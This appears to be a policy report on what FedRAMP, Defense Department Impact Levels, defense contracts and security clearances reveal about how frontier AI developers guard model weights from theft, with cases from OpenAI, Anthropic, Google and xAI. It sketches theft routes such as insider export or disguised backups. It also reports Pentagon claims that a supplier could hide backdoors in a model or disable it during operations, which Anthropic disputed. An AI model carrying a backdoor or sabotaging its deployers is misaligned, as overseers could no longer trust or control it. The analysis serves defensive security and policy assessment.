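In the May 2025 text, FedRAMP wrote that providers "MUST" apply all the indicators to every part of the service within the assessment scope. By December, FedRAMP had changed the word to "SHOULD" in its *Key Security Indicators* (2025). The current rules, which took effect in July 2026, still use "SHOULD". In standards of this kind, "must" normally marks a requirement, and "should" marks a strong recommendation that a company can depart from for a good reason.

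The change is smaller than it sounds. In the Moderate pilot, providers had to address every indicator and automate the checks for at least 70% of them, according to the blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The current rules require a Class C provider to have two automated checks for each indicator, which would make little sense if it could ignore some of them. Taken together, the rules seem to allow a provider to leave an indicator unapplied in part of the service, but not to skip it altogether. A thief may need only one such part, so a customer would want to know where the exceptions are.

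Some of the indicators have also become vaguer. The first list required providers to encrypt all federal and sensitive information in storage. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) instead requires information to be "encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification". The new wording lets good engineers find a better solution and leaves more to the assessor's judgment.

FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the Moderate pilot valued the collaboration but were unsure how deep and how broad their tests had to be. The pilot ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions.

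### Which AI developers hold an authorization

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform. OpenAI's listing in the FedRAMP marketplace is labeled "20x Pilot" and gives January 9, 2026 as the certification date. That date probably belongs to an earlier authorization at the Low level, since OpenAI now lists both levels for the two products.

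OpenAI obtained its FedRAMP authorization with the help of a priority track, which FedRAMP opened in August 2025 for conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. Most of the conditions that FedRAMP (2025) set concerned a service's usefulness to the government. A service needed business features such as single sign-on, a place on the GSA's purchasing schedule, and either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

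One condition required model information gained from training on a customer's data to stay in the customer's environment unless there was permission to move it, but no condition dealt with the theft of a developer's weights. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. Companies on the priority track got extra support and could submit their evidence outside the usual window, but they still had to meet the pilot's requirements. A place on the track is therefore evidence of demand, not of any security beyond what the authorization already shows.

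The authorization covers federal versions of the two products. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes them as having more access restrictions and fewer features than the commercial versions. The federal version of ChatGPT offers only chat mode and searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. Software that uses the federal API has to send requests to a separate government address. A company that already has a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can't convert it and has to move its users to a new one.

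Other customers can infer less from the review, because the assessor examined a product with fewer features, and so fewer ways for an attacker to get in, than the one most businesses use. The review didn't cover consumer ChatGPT. But the federal versions run OpenAI's latest models, which included GPT-5.5 at the time of the announcement, so the weights on the federal servers are as valuable to a thief as those on the commercial ones.

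Google also has its own authorization. FedRAMP lists *Gemini for Government* as holding a 20x certification at Class B, formerly the Low level, since January 21, 2026.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude for Government don't make clear whether the authorized environment is Anthropic's own or a cloud host's. In its answers to questions from government customers, Anthropic calls Claude for Government its "FedRAMP-High authorized product" and directs anyone who wants the security package to FedRAMP. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* instead describes the product as "deployed inside" an environment with a High authorization. If that environment belongs to a host, the authorization may reveal little about Anthropic's own staff and systems. Claude Enterprise, the company's ordinary business product, has no FedRAMP authorization.

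| Developer | Product | Level | Whose authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API | Moderate (Class C), from the 20x pilot | OpenAI's |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Low (Class B), 20x | Google's |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government | High, according to Anthropic | Unclear from Anthropic's descriptions |

The levels in the table reflect which government data each product may handle and how much evidence the provider supplied for it, so the table does not rank the three companies. Google, for example, could have a Low certificate for a new chatbot and excellent protection for its training systems, or the reverse.

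Anthropic also points out that FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, and that a model is only a software component of one. A set of weights therefore cannot have a FedRAMP authorization. For example, the search company Perplexity, the second to join the priority track, offers a service that uses models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedScoop. Even a thorough review of that service would not show how those developers store their weights. Perplexity's product was among the marketplace's recent additions in November 2026, but the marketplace also lists services that are not yet certified.

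### Which of a developer's systems the review covers

In the pilot that OpenAI went through, rule FRR-MAS-01 in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) required the assessment to cover every resource that was "likely" to handle federal agencies' data, or to affect whether that data stayed secret, accurate and available. Anything that met neither condition stayed out. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) keeps almost the same wording under a new code, MAS-CSO-IIR.

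Some of the definitions are broad and others are loose. FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data in its glossary as whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. Handling covers anything done with data, and resources include employees and policies as well as machines and code. But "likely" means only "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", and the provider draws the boundary, so two careful companies with the same systems could draw it differently.

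Scope is easiest to determine for inference servers, which load the weights and answer queries. Those that serve federal customers are in scope because they process everything an agency types. This helps protect the weights, because the assessor has to consider who can log in to machines that hold a copy, what the logs record and where the machines can send data.

Servers that work only for commercial customers can be left out of the FedRAMP assessment if they are properly separate. OpenAI has a government address for API requests, but the address doesn't show whether separate machines handle those requests. If they do, the same weights are probably also on commercial servers that the FedRAMP assessor never examined.

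A FedRAMP authorization usually does not cover the training cluster. OpenAI promises not to train models on its federal customers' data, so that data should never reach the cluster. One could argue that the cluster still affects the data, because an attacker who tampered with training might produce a model that gives agencies false answers or leaks what they type. A provider could reply that this is possible but not likely, and that the assessor can check the step at which finished weights enter the federal service. The argument for including the cluster is much stronger if it shares a network or administrator accounts with the federal service, since an intruder could then move from one to the other.

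Research code is in scope if it runs in the federal service. Code for a new training method is out of scope, even if a foreign government would very much like to have it. Shared code libraries and the systems that turn code into a finished product are harder to classify. If a researcher can change a library that will soon be part of the federal service, both the library and the system that builds it belong in the review. An earlier FedRAMP draft, which the National Law Review quotes, said that development environments and corporate email, among other things, might be out of scope if a breach there was unlikely to affect federal information directly.

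Whether a staff laptop is in scope depends on what its user can do. A laptop that an engineer uses to manage the federal servers is in scope, because losing control of it could expose agencies' data. A researcher's laptop with no route to those servers is out of scope, even if it holds a complete copy of the weights. According to the FAR.AI talk, such copies sometimes exist.

These results make sense because the rule protects the agencies' data, not the developer's weights. Altering the weights could damage that data, so the rule gives the provider a reason to guard against tampering, but someone can copy the weights without changing the data.

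The weights may still benefit if the developer extends the stronger logins and automated checks of its federal service to the training cluster. An outsider can't assume this, but an agency could learn a lot. OpenAI lets agencies see its assessment scope and supporting evidence through its trust portal. The public can see much less, although FedRAMP's marketplace pages have listed the outside services within each product's scope since November 2026.

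FedRAMP's incident reporting rules have the same limit. A provider must report an incident if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. An intruder on a federal inference server could probably read agencies' questions as well as the weights, so the developer would have to report the break-in. If a spy copied the same weights from a separate training cluster without accessing agency data, FedRAMP would not require the developer to report the theft, though a contract or another law might.

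## AI models hosted in government and classified clouds

A federal agency can use a developer's models without connecting to the developer's servers. Amazon, Google and other cloud companies run separate data centers for government customers and can load a copy of a model there. The developer can then truthfully advertise that its models run in a cloud approved for sensitive or even classified data. The security rules for the most sensitive of these clouds go well beyond FedRAMP's, but they apply mainly to the company that runs the cloud.

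### What the Impact Levels require

The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the data is. The department's IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency, sets the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which starts from FedRAMP's lists of controls. IL2, for public and other low-risk data, adds almost nothing to those lists, since a service with a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization qualifies automatically. IL4 normally builds on the Moderate list, while IL5 and IL6 build on the High list.

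| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Staff who run the service | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Software barriers on shared machines are enough | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons", with a background check | Usually reachable from the internet; defense users normally connect over private links |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | Separate hardware from customers outside the federal government | The same, with a deeper check for most staff who can see customers' data | The same as IL4 |
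| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated hardware in a building approved for classified work | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance | A closed environment, which users reach through the department's Secret network or other approved circuits |

The guide is slightly inconsistent about IL5. One passage requires physical separation from non-federal customers, but another allows software barriers for all unclassified levels. The IL5 rules are under review, according to a note in the guide. Congress has also tightened the staffing rules through its defense bill for fiscal year 2026, which bars citizens of "foreign countries of concern" from the department's cloud resources, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

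For someone trying to steal model weights, the main difference is between IL5 and IL6. An attacker in any country can at least probe most IL5 services over the internet. To reach an IL6 service, the attacker would probably need an insider, physical access, or malware hidden in something staff carry in and install. But DISA expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service, so a flaw in the commercial software may well exist in the classified version too.

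Defense users normally reach IL4 and IL5 services through a gateway called a Cloud Access Point, which filters traffic between the cloud and the military network. The gateway is meant to protect the Defense Department from the cloud company, and DISA's guide states that it does not protect the application in the cloud.

DISA's guide covers information only up to the Secret level. Above that, other Defense Department policies apply, and the intelligence agencies have approved clouds of their own. The Pentagon now refers to "Impact Level 7", which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes as the level for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. The rules for Top Secret regions are presumably at least as strict as those for IL6, but an outsider can't check them against DISA's guide.

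### The authorization usually belongs to the host

DISA authorizes a specific service, not the company that provides it. The assessment covers the service and the parts of the provider's organization that support it, including its corporate network and security policies. A second official, responsible for the military system that will use the service, must then accept the remaining risk.

When an agency uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the provider is Amazon. Bedrock is Amazon's service for running models from many developers. Amazon also has a pair of US regions, called GovCloud, for government and other regulated work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gained approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 within Bedrock in May 2025. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*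 makes clear that Amazon received the authorizations, though AWS's wording could suggest that the government had approved the models themselves.

The reason is the same as for FedRAMP, in the words of Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs*: "AI models are software components, not cloud services."

Claude's authorization levels differ between clouds, which fits this explanation. In April 2025, Claude became available for FedRAMP High and IL2 work on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) described this as groundwork for IL5. But the current product table in Anthropic's *Claude for government* still lists IL5 only for Claude on Bedrock, not on Vertex AI. Anthropic's own security is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the hosts and what each has submitted for review.

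OpenAI's models followed the same path a year later. AWS made GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud on June 3, 2026 (AWS, 2026). Three weeks later, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for all three groups of models within Bedrock. A model can be on sale in a government region before it has the region's approvals. In August, Amazon added two newer OpenAI models, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic explains that Amazon authorizes each Claude model separately, so customers should check Amazon's list of approved models.

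This separate step probably doesn't show that someone has examined how well each developer guards its weights. The 2025 approval also covered two of Meta's Llama models, and the 2026 approval covered GPT OSS and Nemotron. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the approval process can't require a developer to keep its weights secret.

Amazon may still guard the secret weights well. GovCloud's machines are in the United States and only US citizens administer them, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an Amazon blog post. AWS also advertises "zero operator access" for the software that runs the OpenAI models, which presumably means Amazon's staff can't log in to the machines that process customers' queries. If so, a dishonest Amazon employee would also find it harder to copy the weights. These measures are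 evidence about Amazon's security, and they protect only Amazon's copies of the weights.

### Who holds the authorization for Claude for Government

Palantir, a defense software company, holds the FedRAMP High authorization for Claude for Government. Anthropic tells customers to look for it in FedRAMP's marketplace under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services", because the product runs on Palantir's FedStart platform. Palantir markets FedStart as a way for other companies to run their products in its already accredited environments. Anthropic says the audit firm Schellman did the independent assessment.

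At least three companies were involved when the arrangement began in 2025. Anthropic supplied the application, Palantir supplied the accredited platform, and FedScoop reported that Google Cloud would host it. The public descriptions don't make clear whose machines hold the weights. The companies also announced that Claude would be available through FedStart at IL5, but Anthropic now states that Claude for Government is not an IL5 environment. Such announcements often describe plans, so the current listing is a safer source.

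FedStart helps young companies because much of the work of passing a federal review is already done. For the same reason, the High authorization is weak evidence about Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI's authorization for its federal products is only Moderate, but OpenAI holds it itself, so it is probably better evidence about the developer.

Anthropic is seeking a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise, which runs on the company's own commercial infrastructure. If Anthropic gets it, outsiders would learn more about the company's security from that authorization than from the higher-level one, FedRAMP High, that it advertises now.

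### What is public about classified deployments

DefenseScoop reported that Anthropic was the first large developer on the Defense Department's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir. Its models are also available in Amazon's Secret region, which is at IL6, and its Top Secret regions. Anthropic offers "Claude Gov" models for this work and is piloting Claude for Government in a classified setting.

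On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office.

| Developer | Publicly known classified deployments or agreements | Who runs the site |
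|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov models in Secret and Top Secret regions; a classified pilot of Claude for Government | Amazon for the regions; not stated for the pilot |
| OpenAI | The o3 model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos; the May 2026 agreement for IL6 and IL7 | Los Alamos for o3; not stated in the 2026 announcement |
| Google | The May 2026 agreement for IL6 and IL7 | Not stated in the announcement |
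| xAI | SpaceX's May 2026 agreement for IL6 and IL7 | Not stated in the announcement |

An agreement doesn't show that a company has passed a security review. DefenseScoop couldn't establish whether all eight companies were already authorized for the classified networks, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX, but didn't say how.

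A gap between signing a contract and receiving authorization would be normal at IL6. A provider new to classified work can't get an IL6 authorization until it has a contract, because the government clears a building for classified work only when a contract requires it. At IL4 and IL5, an outside provider usually needs the authorization before it can win the contract.

Google is a special case because it both develops models and runs a large cloud. If it hosts its own models at IL6, the assessors will have examined the developer's staff and buildings. But the authorization would cover only one closed service, not the clusters where Google trains Gemini.

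Anthropic's absence from the May 2026 list is not evidence that it guards its weights badly. The department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk", but DefenseScoop traces their conflict to disagreements over how the military was using Claude.

### From OpenAI's training cluster to a classified supercomputer

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case of a commercial model being moved into a classified system. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists work on nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft were to install it together, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

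OpenAI produced the weights in a training run on computers it owned or, more likely, rented. At that stage, OpenAI and whoever ran the data center controlled the weights. OpenAI did not receive FedRAMP authorization until 2026, and a FedRAMP review would normally leave out a training cluster anyway.

Someone then had to make a complete copy of the model that could leave the building. Many defenses against theft work by making it hard to move a very large file out of the company's systems, but delivery to an isolated site requires an approved way to do that. The risk may be small if two people have to approve each export and the system logs it, but a spy would want to recruit an engineer who could export the model alone. The public accounts of the delivery don't describe how OpenAI handled the export.

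In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and model weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI evidently took the risk of theft during the trip seriously. Carrying the weights by hand also kept them off networks, where a remote attacker might have intercepted them.

Once the weights were on Venado, Los Alamos controlled the machine that held them. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, but Venado was not yet on a classified network, and researchers at first used it for many kinds of science. By late August, the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories could use o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's weights had therefore spent up to three months on Venado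 without that network's protection.

Venado belongs to the Energy Department's laboratories and is not a commercial cloud service, so the Defense Department's Impact Levels don't apply to it. A developer sending a model to Amazon's Secret region would go through the same stages, with Amazon in the laboratory's place. The IL6 authorization would cover Amazon's machines, staff and building, and those protections would extend to the weights once they were inside. It would not cover the training run or the developer's other copies of the weights. It normally wouldn't cover the developer's export system either, unless that system was also part of Amazon's service.

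### What the government copy shows about the original

These deployments show that the developer has some skill. A model at a closed site has to work without the internet, and the developer's engineers can't log in remotely to fix it. Someone has to carry in each new version and follow the site's rules about who may touch the equipment. A developer that has done this has at least dealt with people who plan for foreign spies, and may have learned from them.

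OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the arrangement "keeps cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop", so some of its staff have probably had to work under the rules for cleared personnel. How much credit a developer deserves for the security of a deployment depends on how much of the work it did. OpenAI itself delivered o3 to Los Alamos. For a model on Bedrock, Amazon runs all the machines, and the developer may have had to do little more than supply the model files.

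It is much harder to argue that a developer with such a deployment is more likely to be able to protect its original weights. Cloud companies and agencies want the most capable models, whether or not the developer's own network is secure. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department had sought several providers for its classified networks, including open-source ones, to avoid depending on a single provider. So the department is willing to use models whose weights are public, even on classified networks.

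Securing a copy of the weights at a government site also does not protect the original on the developer's own systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 10% chance per year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing them from a government site. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 10.9% (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). With five government sites, it is about 14.4%. Even if theft from the government site were impossible, the chance would still be 10%. If the developer instead brought its own systems up to the government site's standard, the total risk with one government site would fall to about 2%.

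The calculation probably overstates the added risk, because a sensible thief would concentrate on the weakest copy and might ignore the government ones. But an intelligence service may already be attacking a government site for its data, and could take the weights as well.

The number of hosting sites grows quickly. Claude models run on Anthropic's infrastructure, in Amazon's commercial, GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, on Google's Vertex AI, and inside Palantir's environment. Some of these sites may share machines, and the classified regions use special versions of the models. Government customers also receive new models regularly, and something could go wrong with each delivery to a separate site.

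Developers can limit the number of copies of a model's weights. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows deployment only in the cloud, not "at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field such as vehicles or drones. OpenAI presents this restriction as a way to enforce its limits on military use. The restriction also keeps the weights off hardware that an enemy could capture.

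## The 2025 defense contracts and security-cleared staff

The rules for government clouds apply mainly to the host, whereas a defense contract binds the developer itself, so a contract might seem better evidence that the government has closely examined the developer's own security. In the summer of 2025, four frontier developers signed almost identical agreements with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office.

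### The four awards

OpenAI's award came first, on June 16, 2025. The company was to "develop prototype frontier AI" for both office work and warfighting, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million. The stated purpose was to speed up the military's use of advanced AI, especially "agentic" systems that carry out a series of tasks.

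The companies described fairly ordinary work. OpenAI mentioned health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense. Anthropic planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning it would train its models further on the department's data.

The contract notice for the fourth award, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), names AIQ Phase LLC, not xAI. AIQ Phase is apparently xAI's contracting entity. The notice has the same date and terms as those for Google and Anthropic, and its agreement number comes directly after theirs.

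All four awards are "prototype other transaction agreements". Congress created these agreements so that the Defense Department could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and most of the usual purchasing regulations don't apply to them. Security clauses that are routine in ordinary defense contracts therefore apply only if the two sides include them.

### Why a ceiling is not money spent

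The department may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but it commits money only when it "obligates" a sum. At the time of the award it obligated $1,999,998 to each company, or about $8 million for all four, which is 1% of the $800 million in the headlines. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* points out that the larger total depends on options the department may never use.

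In OpenAI's case, the department had hardly used them nine months later. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, still shows about $2.0 million obligated as of March 31, 2026. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the potential value of the award had risen by one dollar. Breaking Defense had at first contrasted OpenAI's award with big IT contracts that boast huge numbers and guarantee little, but on this record it looks much like them. (The department may also have paid OpenAI through other contracts.)

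The size of an award affects how much it can show about a developer's security. A buyer about to spend $200 million has a much stronger reason to inspect the supplier first than a buyer paying for a $2 million trial.

### Whether security was a selection criterion

In its announcement, CDAO praises the four companies for their models, research and talent, and doesn't mention a security requirement. The public records describe the awards as competitive but don't identify the competition.

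One candidate is CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, a call for proposals that opened on May 1, 2025. Companies entered by submitting a five-minute video. Under the call, a winner might need a facility clearance if the work required one, and CDAO might prefer products already running on government networks or holding an equivalent authorization. Neither was a condition of entry. CDAO expected to award about $50 million through the call that fiscal year, far less than the four contract ceilings but more than the sums it obligated.

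The call relied on the scoring rules of CDAO's online marketplace for AI products. The version in CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) took effect in September, after the awards. Assessors give 15% of the score for defining the problem, 40% for the solution, 35% for advancing the state of the art and 10% for the business model. Applicants also state their facility clearance, foreign ownership, Impact Level and FedRAMP status for officials who might later buy the product, but these answers "are not part of the assessment process".

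If CDAO chose the four developers under similar rules, a company with careless security could have scored as well as one with excellent security. Officials may have reviewed the companies' security afterwards, while negotiating terms, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The choice of xAI does not suggest a long review either. A former Pentagon contracting official, quoted by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren suspects that Elon Musk's government role helped xAI. The timing doesn't prove that, but it left little time to review a new supplier's security thoroughly.

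### The security terms that defense work can carry

Many ordinary defense contracts include DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It covers sensitive but unclassified military information, such as technical drawings, on the contractor's own systems. The contractor must protect those systems, report a cyber incident within 72 hours, and preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days in case investigators want them.

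The clause relies on NIST SP 800-171 to define "protect". The version the department has been using contains 110 requirements, including multi-factor login for important accounts, limits on access, and encryption. For years, most contractors graded themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so scores can go as low as −203.

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it could not rely on these self-assessments. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110, and for many contracts an outside assessor has to check them. Level 3 adds requirements from a tougher standard, NIST SP 800-172, and government assessors check compliance. The department began including CMMC requirements in contracts in November 2025, four months after the last of the AI awards.

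The four agreements are not public, and none of these terms is known to apply to them, but CDAO may well have negotiated similar ones. Anthropic has an SP 800-171 attestation, which is some evidence of baseline controls. The strength of that evidence depends on who did the assessment and which of Anthropic's systems it covered.

Even where the DFARS clause applies, it covers only the systems that handle the department's information. As with FedRAMP, that would normally leave out the main training cluster and any theft of weights from it. Anthropic's plan to fine-tune models on defense data would have extended the clause to Anthropic's own machines if the data was sensitive and the company trained on those machines rather than inside a government cloud.

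Classified work comes under a separate system, the National Industrial Security Program, in which the government examines the company and its people before sharing any classified information.

### How people and companies get clearances

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. An employer or agency has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information, and they normally have to be US citizens. The applicant fills in a long form about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

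Officials then decide whether to trust the person, using 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and past handling of protected information. Automated checks continue after the clearance is granted. Foreign intelligence services look for many of the same weaknesses when they recruit people, so this vetting is relevant to preventing the theft of model weights. It can still fail, as it did with Edward Snowden, who had a Top Secret clearance when he copied the National Security Agency's files.

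A company that needs access to classified information must get a facility clearance, which applies to the company rather than to a building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then looks at who owns and controls the company, especially whether foreigners do, and makes sure its key managers have clearances. The company must sign a security agreement, appoint a security officer, run a program to detect insider threats, report suspicious contacts and accept inspections.

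A company with a facility clearance needs a further approval to keep classified material in its own offices. Some cleared companies do all their classified work at government sites.

Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which DCSA granted after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related case, adds that members of its staff received clearances.

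This is better evidence of security than the $200 million award. Counterintelligence officials spent a year and a half on the company, and cleared companies can get advice from DCSA about how foreign spies operate, which should make a developer somewhat better at recognizing attempts to recruit its researchers. But DCSA's job is to protect classified information, and the weights of a commercial model are not classified. The public accounts don't indicate that DCSA examined how Anthropic stores them.

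### A cleared team is not a cleared company

Developers' public statements about cleared staff mostly concern people who work with government customers. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI presented the cleared staff in its 2026 Pentagon agreement as a way to keep control over the safety of its models, not as a defense against spies. OpenAI probably also has a facility clearance, since contractors' employees usually get their clearances through a cleared company.

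The Pentagon has been less specific, and its notices for the 2025 awards don't mention clearances.

None of these statements covers everyone who can access the model weights. That group might include researchers, the engineers who run the training clusters, administrators of the login system, and staff at the companies that own the data centers. Many of these people never deal with a government customer.

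Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people can reach a developer's weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing them for a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.1% a year. If 20 of the 200 had clearances, and a clearance halved the risk from each of them, the total would fall only to about 17.3%. If all 200 had clearances, it would fall to about 9.5%. The developer could get about the same reduction, without anyone's permission, by cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 100.

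It would need permission to clear all 200. The government grants clearances to people who need classified information for their work. Most AI researchers don't, and many are not US citizens. A developer can run its own background checks on them, but it can't search the government's intelligence files. Outsiders should therefore assume that a developer's "cleared staff" are a fairly small team unless the developer gives details.

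### Microsoft's digital escorts

A clearance also doesn't show whether its holder has the technical skill to spot an attack. The best-known example is Microsoft's supervision of its engineers in China, who worked on Defense Department cloud systems for about a decade until ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025.

Foreign engineers were not allowed to work directly on these systems, which held sensitive unclassified data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China explained what needed fixing and provided the commands, and the escort entered them into the government system. The escort was supposed to stop anything harmful.

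Many escorts couldn't tell whether an engineer's work was malicious. ProPublica found that they often had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and their pay was not much above the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted that the work wasn't malicious but had no real way of knowing. If an engineer had supplied a program with an innocent name that secretly copied data, an escort without programming skills would probably have run it.

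Microsoft told ProPublica that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts to protect sensitive information. It also had an internal process for reviewing requests. These measures may have stopped some attacks, and ProPublica did not report that any engineer had sabotaged a system or stolen data. Even so, within days of the story, Microsoft announced that teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later ordered an outside audit of the program.

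The escorts' clearances may have been sound. Investigators had checked whether the escorts were loyal and reliable, and no one has suggested that they weren't. The mistake was to treat the clearances as evidence of competence too.

A developer could make the same mistake with its weights by requiring a cleared employee to approve every transfer of large files out of the training cluster when that employee can't read the transfer script. An attacker who has taken over an engineer's account could then label a copy of the weights as a routine backup and get it approved.

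### What became of the awards in 2026

| Developer | Latest public figure for money obligated | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $2.0 million (March 2026) | Award extended to June 2027; agreements to work on classified networks |
| Anthropic | About $2.0 million (August 2025) | Pentagon canceled the award and labeled the company a supply-chain risk |
| Google | About $2.0 million (July 2025) | Included in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks |
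| xAI | About $2.0 million (July 2025) | Reported deal for classified systems in February 2026; its owner, SpaceX, included in the May agreements |

The conflict with Anthropic began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every department contract for AI services.

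This was a change in what the Pentagon would accept. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's 2025 award to the company had required all uses to comply with OpenAI's policies, which at the time prohibited using its models to develop weapons.

On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the models insecure. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services as a company essential to national security. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to military systems and the second that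 it is essential to them.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic says the department also canceled the award worth up to $200 million.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's security argument in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down its models once they are running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

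The government then relied on the narrower claim that a hostile supplier might tamper with a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, and testing might not find a well-hidden change. The judge answered that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic's public disagreement with the department set it apart from them.

The timing also suggests that the dispute was about terms. The department had not recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026, even though it had used Claude since 2024 and had put the company through DCSA's vetting. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Someone who believed Anthropic was likely to sabotage military systems is unlikely to have been so keen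 to sign a new contract with it.

Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

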